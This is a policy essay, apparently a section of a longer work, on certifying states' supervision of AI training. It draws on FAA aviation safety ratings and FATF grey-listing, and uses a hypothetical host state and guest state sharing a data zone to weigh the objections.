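The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits states' supervision of their airlines and publishes each state's level of compliance. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately assesses whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards. Airlines from a country whose regulator meets them (Category 1) can apply to start flights to the United States. Those from a country whose regulator does not (Category 2) can keep their existing services but cannot add new ones.

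In May 2021 the FAA moved Mexico to Category 2. Mexican airlines could not open new American routes, and Delta had to stop selling seats under its own name on flights operated by its partner Aeromexico, according to AIN's *FAA Downgrades Mexico’s Safety Rating to Category 2* (2021). The rating applied to Mexico's regulator, so even a careful Mexican airline lost business. Mexico was back in Category 1 by April 2025, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025).

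This model is the closest to what Trager and colleagues want. A state with a large market judged another state's supervision by international standards and imposed a limited penalty without waiting for other governments. For AI, a similar penalty could stop new chip deliveries to a state while letting it use the chips it already has. Governments would agree to this more easily than to a complete ban.

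### Certifying a data zone's host and guest

Under the 2023 proposal, importers would require a model to have been trained in a certified jurisdiction. For an ordinary data centre, the jurisdiction is the state where it is located. For the hall that Tern B rents, it could be host state H, where the chips are, or guest state B, whose law applies there. Both states should need a certificate, because different states would be responsible for the proposed licences.

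| What must have a licence | State responsible in a data zone | If that state is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Guest | Nobody makes Tern B test the half-trained model |
| Companies that train them | Guest, with help from the home state | A shell company gets a licence |
| Large data centres | Host | Nobody counts the chips or identifies the customers |

If H passed and B did not, B would be the lax party. H's certificate should not cover a hall where H has agreed not to apply its own rules. Otherwise, a certified host could sell access to the law of any uncertified state. H could solve the problem by applying the training rules it would already have as a certified state, and leaving B's law to govern matters such as privacy. If H refused, importers should treat Tern's model as uncertified, and H should risk losing its certificate.

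If B passed and H failed, chip exporters should refuse to supply H however good B's record was, because the chips would stay on H's territory if the two states fell out. Whether importers should accept Tern's model is a harder question. B could make up for part of H's failure if a treaty let B's inspectors enter the hall at any time and obliged H to disconnect the hall on request. But B would be relying on a promise from a state that had just failed an audit. Importers would be safer refusing the model, even though this would also penalise a guest state that had done its job.

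Certifying both states would not by itself close the gap at the Saudi draft's virtual hubs, where each state could leave the supervision of a training run to the other. Auditors might find that Saudi Arabia supervises its data centres well and that Portugal supervises its developers well, but miss that neither supervises a Portuguese company's training run in Riyadh. They would therefore have to read the agreement for each data zone and find out which official could order a run to stop and who would carry out the order.

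The rule would also have to cover the whole training run. Otherwise Tern could do most of the training in an uncertified zone, copy the model to a certified one and finish it there.

The scheme would cover only civilian AI, so a government could train a military model in a private hub without affecting its own certificate or the host state's. Even if the scheme covered military AI, an auditor would have trouble finding the relevant rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out defence and national security because governments often do not publish their rules in these areas, and outsiders cannot tell an unpublished rule from one that does not exist.

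### Objections to certification

Powerful states may escape penalties under such a scheme. None of the countries on FATF's lists in February 2021 belonged to the G20. The FAA did downgrade Russia, but it noted that no airline was then flying scheduled services between Russia and the United States, so the downgrade had little immediate effect. If an organisation withdrew the United States' certificate, it would be telling its other members to give up American models, which few of them could do without serious harm.

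The scheme could still work against jurisdiction shopping without disciplining the United States or China. A lax host or guest is more likely to be a smaller state that needs foreign chips and customers, and Mexico's downgrade shows that the United States will sometimes penalise an important partner. Powerful states could do more damage by protecting other states from penalties. The United States has approved large chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, partly for strategic reasons, and would have to be willing to stop them if either country failed an audit.

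A state might also pass the right laws and never use them. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012, but they accept that the effect on money laundering is hard to measure. FATF tries to address this by also assessing whether a country achieves eleven practical outcomes. AI auditors could similarly examine a regulator's inspection record and check a few cases themselves. Malta, for example, ignored a clear warning about the *Erika*'s managers, and an auditor might have discovered this from its files on the company but not from its laws.

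Poorer states could fail certification because they lack staff. According to the Commonwealth Lawyers Association, FATF grey-listed 22 of Africa's 54 states in its fourth round of evaluations, and eight were still on the list in February 2026. Trager and colleagues would let a state ask the international organisation to monitor its developers but keep the power to punish them itself. This could suit a small guest state such as B, provided it acted on what the monitors reported. Sharing a regulator does not guarantee a pass. In April 2025, six Caribbean states that the FAA rates together under one aviation authority were in Category 2, the failing rating. A state with no large data centres or data zones could reasonably get a much simpler audit, since it would have little to supervise.

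The lack of agreed AI standards is the hardest of these problems to solve quickly. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's International Telecommunication Union, says that formal standards often take 18 to 36 months to write, that few firms adopt them, and that many delegations from poorer countries cannot afford to take part. States with leading AI companies may also refuse to share the technical knowledge that a good standard requires.

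Certification could start with duties that do not depend on an agreed definition of a dangerous model. It could require a state to keep a register of large data centres and their main customers, receive notice before a large training run, investigate serious incidents, and have the legal power and access to stop a run. Auditors could check all of these now. B, which has no rules on training and no inspectors, would fail. But a state that received every notice and never objected might pass, because auditors would have no agreed limit to hold it to.
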